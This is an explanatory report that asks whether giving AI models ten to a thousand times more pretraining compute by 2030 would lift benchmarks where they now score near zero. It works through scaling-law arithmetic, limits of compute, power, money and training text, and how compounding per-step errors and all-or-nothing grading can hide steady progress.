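# Would scaling pretraining alone lift benchmarks where AI models score near zero?

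## What exactly is being asked?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The first and broadest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and code. Developers and outside researchers test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Scores on many benchmarks have risen steeply as developers have put more computation into pretraining and made many other improvements. On some benchmarks, however, successive generations of models have scored at or near zero.

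The question is whether benchmark scores that are now near zero would rise within a few years if developers gave pretraining ten to a thousand times more computation and changed nothing else. The answer depends on how one defines "near zero", "rise" and "nothing else".

### How developers train and test a model

Before pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "The capital of France is", for example, a well-trained model puts nearly all of its probability on "Paris". Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a base model. A base model continues text and does not necessarily answer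 questions. After the line "How do I boil an egg?", it may produce a recipe or three more questions like those on a cookery forum.

Researchers measure the scale of pretraining by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). They measure the result by the loss, the average error of next-token prediction on text the model has not seen. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so lower is better. No model can reach an average loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "My favourite colour is". The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI concedes that it does not know how large that part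 is for its own test data.

Post-training covers everything that developers do to a base model after pretraining. They may fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Microsoft (2026), for example, reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher and higher on competition mathematics and programming tests over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, with no further pretraining. In an account it calls simplified, OpenAI describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit abilities already latent in the base model. Elicitation, in this sense, means drawing out an ability by prompting, sampling or light training.

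A developer can also use compute while the model is answering, to let it reason for longer or make more attempts. This test-time compute can have a large effect. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with company data, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points when the testers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium. On the hard software tasks of *SWE-Nexus* (2026), the average pass@k for twelve models, meaning the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, rose from 7.4% with one attempt to 10.2% with four. Neither gain involved changing the models. According to OpenAI, reasoning step by step before answering greatly increases what a model can do without changing its measured loss.

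Scores also depend on the method of grading. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how computer-use agents cope with conflicts between agents, GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7% of the tasks outright, but its mean score for the same work was 66.8%.

### Which benchmarks count as near zero?

A benchmark's floor, the score a model would get by guessing, is rarely exactly zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it is 25%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls models near zero when their accuracies are all within a few percentage points of the floor. A near-zero benchmark is one on which the best available models score at most a few percent, or no better than guessing. The definition is limited to the best models because small or old models score near zero on many tests that newer ones do well on.

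Several benchmarks from 2026 meet this definition, or met it when they appeared:

- Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, posed 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68, and four other models scored 0%.
- Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, gave nine models a working program and its documentation and had them write new source code that behaves identically. No model fully solved any of the 200 tasks.
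- Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Briefcase from office projects scattered over thousands of files. The best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.
- GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on 2 November 2026, sets tasks of up to eight hours in eleven fields. The leading model managed 12% overall, so GDPx as a whole does not qualify. Its law section does: Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) puts every model there at zero, and only one above zero in finance.

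The GDPx figures come from press accounts and are the least reliable of the four. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance example in which the model has to find the facts of a mock private-equity deal in about 2,000 files.

Benchmarks can leave this group quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, has already left it, although every frontier model scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Every model initially scored zero on ProgramBench, but within about a week one of its creators announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at the high and xhigh settings of reasoning effort (Lieret, 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*). One task in 200 is 0.5%, so the benchmark remained near zero by the definition above.

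### What counts as movement, and by when?

In this report, a benchmark moves when the best score rises from under 2% to over 10% and the difference is larger than sampling noise would explain. These thresholds are a convention. A rise from 0.1% to 1% may reflect real progress, but on most tests it means solving one or two more tasks.

Scores vary more by chance when a test has fewer tasks. On a test with 68 tasks, under 2% means at most one solved task and over 10% means at least seven. If two equally able models had eight successes between them, the newer one would have at least seven of them only about 3% of the time, so a change of that size is probably real. On a test with 20 tasks, 10% is only two tasks, and luck could easily account for it. Similar tasks add to the uncertainty, because a long test can then have fewer independent tasks than it seems to. Many of the tasks in *Argo-Bench*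 are variants of 146 underlying scenarios, and the reported uncertainty is about 8 points either way, though that margin shrinks for scores close to zero.

The comparison must also keep the same tasks, grading and number of attempts. Otherwise a score can cross the 10% line because the test was easier.

"A few years" means until about 2030, so the question covers pretraining runs that developers could carry out by then. If scores would rise only with a million times more compute, the answer counts as no.

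### What can a zero mean?

A model can score zero for very different reasons. The task may have so many steps that a model that does each one fairly well still fails somewhere. Or the grading may be all-or-nothing. A ProgramBench solution must pass every hidden test, and the median task has 770 of them. The strongest of the original nine models passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Even on those tasks, it may not have been close to a correct solution, since Yang and colleagues warn that one failed test can imply a fundamental flaw in the program.

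A model may also score near zero because it can't give its answer in the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs written in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check line by line. A model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on known theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. Or the model may lack the ability being tested.

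Some low scores come from flaws in the test or from the product around the model, such as its safety filters, and more pretraining would fix neither. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flawed items or flawed grading in all of them. On one, GPT-5.6-Sol had a reported score of 32% but scored over 87% on the items the experts kept. Nobody has measured a corrected score for the full set. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis attributes part of two leading models' weak results on GDPx to safety filters.

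### Two readings of "alone"

Only pretraining grows on both the strict reading and the fixed-recipe reading. On the strict reading, researchers test the base model by prompting it. They may include instructions and worked examples in the prompt, but they do not train the model further. On the fixed-recipe reading, developers then apply the same post-training and test-time compute as before. "The same" here means the same examples, the same number of training steps and the same allowance of reasoning and attempts. The total compute of these later phases may still rise somewhat, because a bigger model uses more operations per token.

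An invented example shows how far apart the two readings can be. Imagine a benchmark of 200 contracts, in each of which the model must find every clause that conflicts with another and enter the clause numbers in a form. A developer trains two base models, the second with 100 times the pretraining compute of the first, and gets these results:

| | Base model, prompted | After the same post-training, with the same test-time compute |
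|---|---|---|
| Smaller pretraining run | 0% | 1% |
| Run with 100 times the compute | 1% | 14% |

On the strict reading, scaling pretraining alone did not raise the benchmark score, since the larger base model scores only 1%. Perhaps that model can detect the conflicts but tends to continue writing the contract instead of filling in the form. On the fixed-recipe reading, scaling pretraining did raise the score. The same post-training brought the smaller model to only 1% and the larger one to 14%, so the additional 13 points depend on the larger pretraining run.

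The strict reading isolates what pretraining contributes on its own. The fixed-recipe reading is closer to what developers do, because they post-train the models they release. But comparing two released models usually doesn't test either reading, since the newer model may also have new post-training and a larger test-time budget. For example, the model that first solved a ProgramBench task was new to the benchmark and ran at high reasoning effort, and readers can't tell from the announcement how much its pretraining contributed.

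### More compute or better methods?

The question is only about scaling pretraining, which means training a larger model, training on more text of the same kind, or both. Scaling lowers the loss, but a developer can also lower it with the same number of operations by finding a better method, such as a more efficient model design or a better selection of text.

The distinction matters for benchmarks in particular because scores also depend on the choice of data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared models pretrained on different collections of text and found that scores were higher where the word statistics of the training text matched those of the benchmark more closely. A developer who added legal documents to the training text might well raise a model's score on a law benchmark without using more compute, and it would be a mistake to credit scaling with that gain.

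In practice, outsiders can rarely separate the two. Fabricio F. (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recorded 62 AI systems and found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Developers may not separate them either. OpenAI attributes the rapid fall of its loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments, without saying how much each contributed. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from scaling ladders, in which researchers train a series of models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute.

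### Why a flat line is a problem for forecasters

Forecasters usually extend a trend. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss or accuracy to compute, model size or amount of data, and researchers fit it to small, cheap models to predict how a large, expensive one will perform. The method fails when all of the small models score near zero, because there is then, as van Adrichem and colleagues put it, "no trend to extrapolate".

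Their main example is Delphi, a series of base models trained with increasing compute and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. The model trained with 10²³ FLOP scored 25.9%, which counts as movement on the strict reading. A standard scaling law underpredicted that score by 12 points, even when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP.

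Developers want to predict what a large run will achieve before they pay for it. Safety teams have a stronger reason, since a dangerous ability could likewise appear in a large model after none of the smaller ones showed any sign of it. Still, GSM8K is far easier than an open Erdős problem or a day's legal work. Delphi's scores before the largest run gave little sign that the next tenfold increase in scale would improve them.

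## How much more pretraining can be done by 2030, and what would it do to the loss?

The loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, even while a benchmark score stays at zero, so researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how far ten or a thousand times more pretraining would lower it. Whether developers can carry out such runs by 2030 depends on chips, power, money and training text.

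### The scaling law for loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law. The exponent for compute is about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to about 89% of its previous value. This holds only while the model and the amount of text grow together. If either stays fixed, the gains from increasing the other shrink.

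Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would grow 5.5 times and the training text only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the model and the text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each. They argue that Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how well short training runs could perform, because they used the same schedule for adjusting the parameters in runs of every length.

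Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss with this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

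Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore about 6 × N × D.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the second formula, that took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The loss then follows in three steps:

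- 70 billion to the power of 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by 4,870 is 0.083. This is the model-size term.
- 1.4 trillion to the power of 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by 2,520 is 0.163. This is the data term.
- Adding the irreducible loss gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

With 100 times the compute, the parameters and the tokens each grow tenfold. The model-size term shrinks by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.34, which is 2.19, and the data term by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.28, which is 1.91. The same method gives the other rows:

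| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

The reducible part of the loss, the sum of the two middle terms, falls from 0.247 to 0.124 with 100 times the compute, so each hundredfold increase removes about half of what remains. The change looks small in terms of probabilities. At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average over all tokens. A thousand times more compute raises this to about 17%, and even a perfect model would reach only about 18%.

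These figures depend on the fitted constants, which were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the position and colour of the points in a published chart. They found that the constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the program that searched for the best values had stopped too early and partly because the published values were rounded too much. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

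With the new constants, the losses in the example become 1.97, 1.92, 1.89 and 1.86. The reducible part starts smaller, at 0.157, and shrinks a little faster, by 56% with each hundredfold increase in compute. With the original constants, the run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute reaches 1.81, already below the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for the irreducible loss. The two fits differ this way even though they use essentially the same data, so an estimate of the irreducible loss is much less certain than an estimate of the improvement from the next tenfold increase in compute.

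Later work mostly supports the recommendation to grow the model and its training text together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after varying the original analysis in several ways. The exact formula is more open to dispute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative and tests both on runs far outside the range used for fitting. Chinchilla's formula had about six times the alternative's error when both were fitted to a restricted part of one collection of runs, but the errors were nearly equal when both were fitted to the full collection.

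### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these laws show very poor returns, though many people in the industry cite them as a reason to build larger models. He starts from the exponent of 0.05 in the work of Kaplan and colleagues, which means that halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times the compute of the model before and were visibly better, but in most other fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. In computer science, compute needs that rise this steeply usually mean that a method works by brute force.

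Ord argues that better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss but do not change how steeply the compute requirement rises from there. He accepts that AI has improved quickly and attributes much of that to the extraordinary growth in spending. The economic value of the models may also grow much faster than the technical measures do.

The arithmetic is correct for the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no term for irreducible loss. With Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute would halve a loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible. The reducible part is a more sensible measure, and halving it takes a hundredfold increase in compute instead of a millionfold one. That is still expensive, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much ability a given fall in loss brings, which neither formula measures.

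OpenAI argues in its November 2026 post on pretraining that progress will appear to slow as the loss approaches the irreducible loss, but that smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The post does not derive this claim, and OpenAI cannot say how close its models are to the irreducible loss.

There is still a plausible reason to expect something similar. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) points out that the world contains a huge number of individually rare things. A model that has read trillions of tokens may still have a poor understanding of something that appears only once in every hundred billion. More text lets it learn such things, but they hardly affect the average loss because they are rare. A specialist task could depend on that kind of knowledge.

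Chinchilla provides some evidence of how a small drop in loss affects benchmarks. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The original formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The difference is less than 0.06, a little less than Chinchilla would gain from ten times more compute. Accuracy rose from 60.0% for Gopher to 67.6% for Chinchilla on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 71.6% to 82.3% on RACE-h, a reading test.

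A small fall in loss can therefore come with a substantial gain in scores. Some of Chinchilla's gain may have other causes, since it also used a slightly different mix of text and a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Gopher was also already far above MMLU's floor of 25%, so the comparison doesn't show what the same fall in loss would do on a benchmark where both models score zero.

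### How large are the largest runs?

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. Nesov assumes that developers use 40% of the chips' speed and that a run lasts three and a half months, about 9.2 million seconds. For 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, this gives roughly 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov estimates that the runs behind Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which probably used about that many chips, each took around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

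| Year | Training system | Compute of a run | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (Abilene, Texas) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | A system on the same trend | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $140 billion |

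The rows for 2022 and 2024 are estimates of runs that took place. Those for 2026 and 2028 show what the hardware would allow if a developer used a whole system for one run. Nesov calculates from the first three systems that the compute available for frontier training has grown by a factor of about 3.55 a year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a faster rate. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, by Heffernan, reports Epoch's February 2026 estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For frontier models trained since 2018, Epoch also estimates that the number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. Together these multiply to only about 3.6-fold a year, so they do not fully account for the fivefold rate.

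Training runs can't keep lengthening at this pace for much longer. A run of three and a half months that lengthened by half every year would last nearly 18 months after four years, and its chips and training methods would be out of date by the end. If runs stop getting longer, the other two sources give growth of about 2.4 times a year.

### Chips, power and money

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Some of that growth came from factories switching from other chips to AI chips, which each factory can do only once. One commenter on Nesov's post expects chip factory capacity to become a constraint around 2028.

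Power use also rises, because computing performance grows faster than energy efficiency. Heffernan cites a study of leading AI supercomputers by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in which performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and energy efficiency by only 1.34. At those rates, the power a leading system draws grows nearly 1.9 times a year, or about twelvefold in four years. Heffernan estimates that the leading systems of 2030 will each draw several gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

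Money may be the tightest limit. Nesov estimates that the cost of a frontier training system grows by a factor of 2.35 each year. Nesov calls a $140 billion system in 2028 "still borderline plausible", but the same trend leads to $770 billion by 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay that unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper for the same performance, a rate Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year. Another commenter thinks this is too low and suggests 1.56, arguing that chip production would continue to expand. The difference is large for forecasts to 2050, but from 2028 to 2030 compute would grow about 2 times at the lower rate and about 2.4 times at the higher one.

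### Is there enough text?

The formula assumes that a developer can always find more text of the same kind. Suppose instead that Chinchilla's developers had only their original 1.4 trillion tokens. The data term would stay at 0.163 and the loss would never fall below 1.85, however large the model became. Spending 100 times the compute on a larger model alone would bring the loss to 1.87, worse than the 1.86 from ten times the compute with enough text.

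Large training runs need a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens, which would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, reach a given loss with less compute, but training them most efficiently takes more tokens per active parameter. According to research that Nesov cites, they need about three times as many when one parameter in eight is active and about six times as many when one in 32 is.

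Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta later found that about 40 was best for its Llama 3 model. Nesov multiplies 40 by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion.

By comparison, Alibaba reported training Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, with no filtering for quality.

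Developers can get more training out of the same text by repeating it. A 2023 study that Nesov cites found that training on the same text up to about five times is not much worse than training on an equal amount of new text, and that up to about 15 repetitions still help somewhat. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times count as 200 trillion, which is half of what the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would need. For the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run, a developer would have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov thinks would probably not work very well.

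These findings may not apply at such a scale, because the study used fewer than a trillion tokens. One commenter suggests that a very large collection of text already repeats itself in effect, since it may contain twenty differently worded explanations of the same equation, so repeating it again would add less. Nesov replies that the loss in the study kept falling for up to 60 repetitions, at least on the text used there, and that the alternative may be to add text so poor that it does more harm than repetition.

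Developers could also train on video or on synthetic (model-generated) text. Either might work, but it would change the kind of data as well as the amount, so such a run would not be a pure case of scaling.

### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Even with enough text, developers often choose not to reach the lowest loss that their compute allows. Chinchilla's ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users pays for every token the model produces, and a smaller model costs less per token, so it can make sense to "overtrain" a smaller model on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio implies.

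Reinforcement learning adds to the incentive, because the model must also generate a lot of text during that phase. Models may be overtrained by a factor of 100, according to an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the chip designer Reiner Pope.

The refitted formula gives an estimate of how much this raises the loss. Suppose a developer has 100 times Chinchilla's compute but keeps the model at 70 billion parameters and trains it on 140 trillion tokens, which is 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The loss falls from 1.97 to 1.91, whereas a balanced run with the same compute would have reached 1.89. A balanced run could have reached 1.91 with only 16 times Chinchilla's compute, so more than four-fifths of the developer's compute went toward making the model cheaper to run rather than lowering the loss.

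With the original constants, the penalty almost disappears. But Besiroglu and colleagues showed that those constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The refit is the better guide here, although 2,000 tokens per parameter is far from the ratios in most of the runs used to fit either set of constants.

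### Why GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT models used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in autumn 2025, attributes this to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving a model.

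Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more, so the company would have had to use about half its chips for three months. It needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Very few sites were large enough for such a run, and splitting it between data centres would have made it less efficient.

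OpenAI could get gains comparable to those from scaling up pretraining by training existing base models to reason, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Many also saw GPT-4.5 as disappointing, which made another large pretraining run look less attractive. Under pressure to release something better by summer 2025, OpenAI chose a model with less pretraining and more post-training.

These reasons are temporary. Data centres take time to build, but companies have been building them. The cost of post-training has grown so quickly that post-training no longer has the same advantage, and Epoch's researchers thought this growth could not last much more than a year. Even so, You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. To train a model 100 times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. A hundredfold increase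 every three years might be feasible, though it would still take nearly fivefold growth each year.

In 2026 there were signs that large pretraining runs had resumed. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported in April that OpenAI had a massive new base model, code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as "a new pre-train". The article groups Spud with Anthropic's Mythos in a new class of larger models but gives no compute figure for either. OpenAI's published losses are another sign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and have fallen since GPT-5.3.

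Better methods could also explain the fall, so it does not prove that runs got larger. Developers have probably returned to larger pretraining runs, but outsiders do not know how much larger because the compute figures are unpublished.

### What a few years can add

The result for 2030 depends mainly on how long spending keeps growing. The table applies the growth rates above to the four years from late 2026.

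| Assumption | Increase by late 2030 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing now (1.4 times a year) | 4 times | 0.6 |
| Nesov's forecast (3.55 times a year until 2028, then 1.4) | 25 times | 1.4 |
| More and faster chips, but no longer runs (2.4 times a year) | 32 times | 1.5 |
| Nesov's current rate continues (3.55 times a year) | 160 times | 2.2 |
| Epoch's rate continues (5 times a year) | 625 times | 2.8 |

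The scenarios in the last two rows would be hard to fund, since a training system that kept up with Nesov's current rate would cost about $770 billion by 2030. The first row is probably too pessimistic, because companies are still building new data centres.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. Nesov's forecast implies a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which is 25 times what the largest 2026 system could do. If today's best base models used no more compute than GPT-4.5, the 2030 run would be over 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) larger than what developers have used so far.

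Pretraining compute will therefore probably grow by one to two and a half orders of magnitude by 2030, with the lower half of that range more likely. A tenfold increase looks likely and a hundredfold increase is possible. A thousandfold increase would require faster growth than even Epoch's rate, or a starting point well below what current hardware allows. The shortage of text and the preference for smaller models both reduce how much a given amount of compute lowers the loss.

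The effect on the loss would be smaller than the first rows of the worked example suggest, because frontier models already use far more compute than Chinchilla did. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has about 500 times Chinchilla's compute, which puts it near the bottom row. From that row, a tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.015 to 0.025, and a hundredfold increase by 0.026 to 0.043, depending on the constants. These figures assume Chinchilla's methods and text, and they extend the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it.

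## Why can a score stay at zero while the model improves?

Whether a lower loss would lift a score of zero depends on why the score is zero, and a model can score zero on a single benchmark for several reasons at once.

### Long chains of steps

Many tasks consist of steps that a model must all get right. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ, which is p multiplied by itself n times. With 100 steps, small differences in p lead to very different scores:

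| Success per step | Error per step | Score on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 98.75% | 1.25% | 28% |

The error halves from each row to the next. The drop from 10% to 5% would hardly show on a benchmark of 200 tasks, where the model would go from solving none to solving about one.

Suppose that each hundredfold increase in pretraining compute halves the error per step, much as it halves the reducible loss. Raising a score from 0.6% to 28% would then take two halvings, or ten thousand times more compute. Developers will probably increase compute by between 10 and about 300 times by 2030, which would raise a score of 0.6% to between 3% and 12%. Only the upper end of that range passes the 10% that counts as movement.

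The starting success rate matters even more. A model with 95% success per step and a model with 90% both score close to zero today. On the same assumption, the first needs about 190 times more compute to reach a score of 10%, while the second needs about 19,000 times more.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Real tasks differ in difficulty. If the success rate per step were 99% on half of the tasks and 91% on the other half, the average would still be 95%, but the model would complete 18% of the tasks instead of 0.6%. Scores on a mixed benchmark therefore tend to rise above zero earlier and increase more gradually than the formula implies.

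The illustration also assumes that the model never corrects itself. If it corrected half of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and its score would rise from 0.6% to 8%. In the illustration, the same gain from pretraining alone would take a hundred times as much compute. A developer might achieve it without extra pretraining, by using reinforcement learning or a larger reasoning budget.

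More pretraining would end a flat stretch of this kind as long as it keeps lowering the error per step. Researchers can check whether it does by testing shorter versions of the same task. A model that completes 60% of the 10-step versions and 36% of the 20-step versions gets about 95% of the steps right, and researchers can track that figure across models while the 100-step score is still near zero. This check doesn't work for every task, because people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts, especially before anyone has solved it (Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, 2023). An open Erdős conjecture is one example.

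### All-or-nothing grading

Strict grading can have the same effect as a long task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating smaller models' performance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

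Their argument starts from the smooth fall of the loss. As the loss falls, the probability p that the model gets any one token of an answer right rises smoothly. Exact-match grading gives credit only if every token is right, so an answer of L tokens earns it with a probability of about pᴸ. Token edit distance counts how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the correct answer. It is about L × (1 − p), so it falls steadily as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics look like this:

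| Success per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, which the formula predicts.

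Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's first author, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and over 92% of those from BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives full credit if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also created jumps on purpose. Larger models were gradually better at classifying single handwritten characters, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the models had to classify several in a row without a mistake.

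Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, not that such abilities are impossible. They also admit that errors on different tokens are not really independent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also criticises part of the BIG-Bench analysis in which a jump counted only if the total change in score was over 100 times the typical change from one model size to the next. This threshold is strict, but it does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from Wei's list.

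In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that users need the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, particularly reasoning tasks, are like the hurdle because one wrong step can spoil the whole result.

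These replies don't refute the mathematics, and strict grading can hide steady progress. A different metric can show whether the model is getting closer to solving the tasks, but it doesn't make the model solve any more of them. Wei accepts that a smoothly improving metric is a reason to expect the strict score to rise eventually, but he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict when. He also notes that the smooth metric doesn't help when models transliterate words into the phonetic alphabet, because even the loss on the correct answers has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

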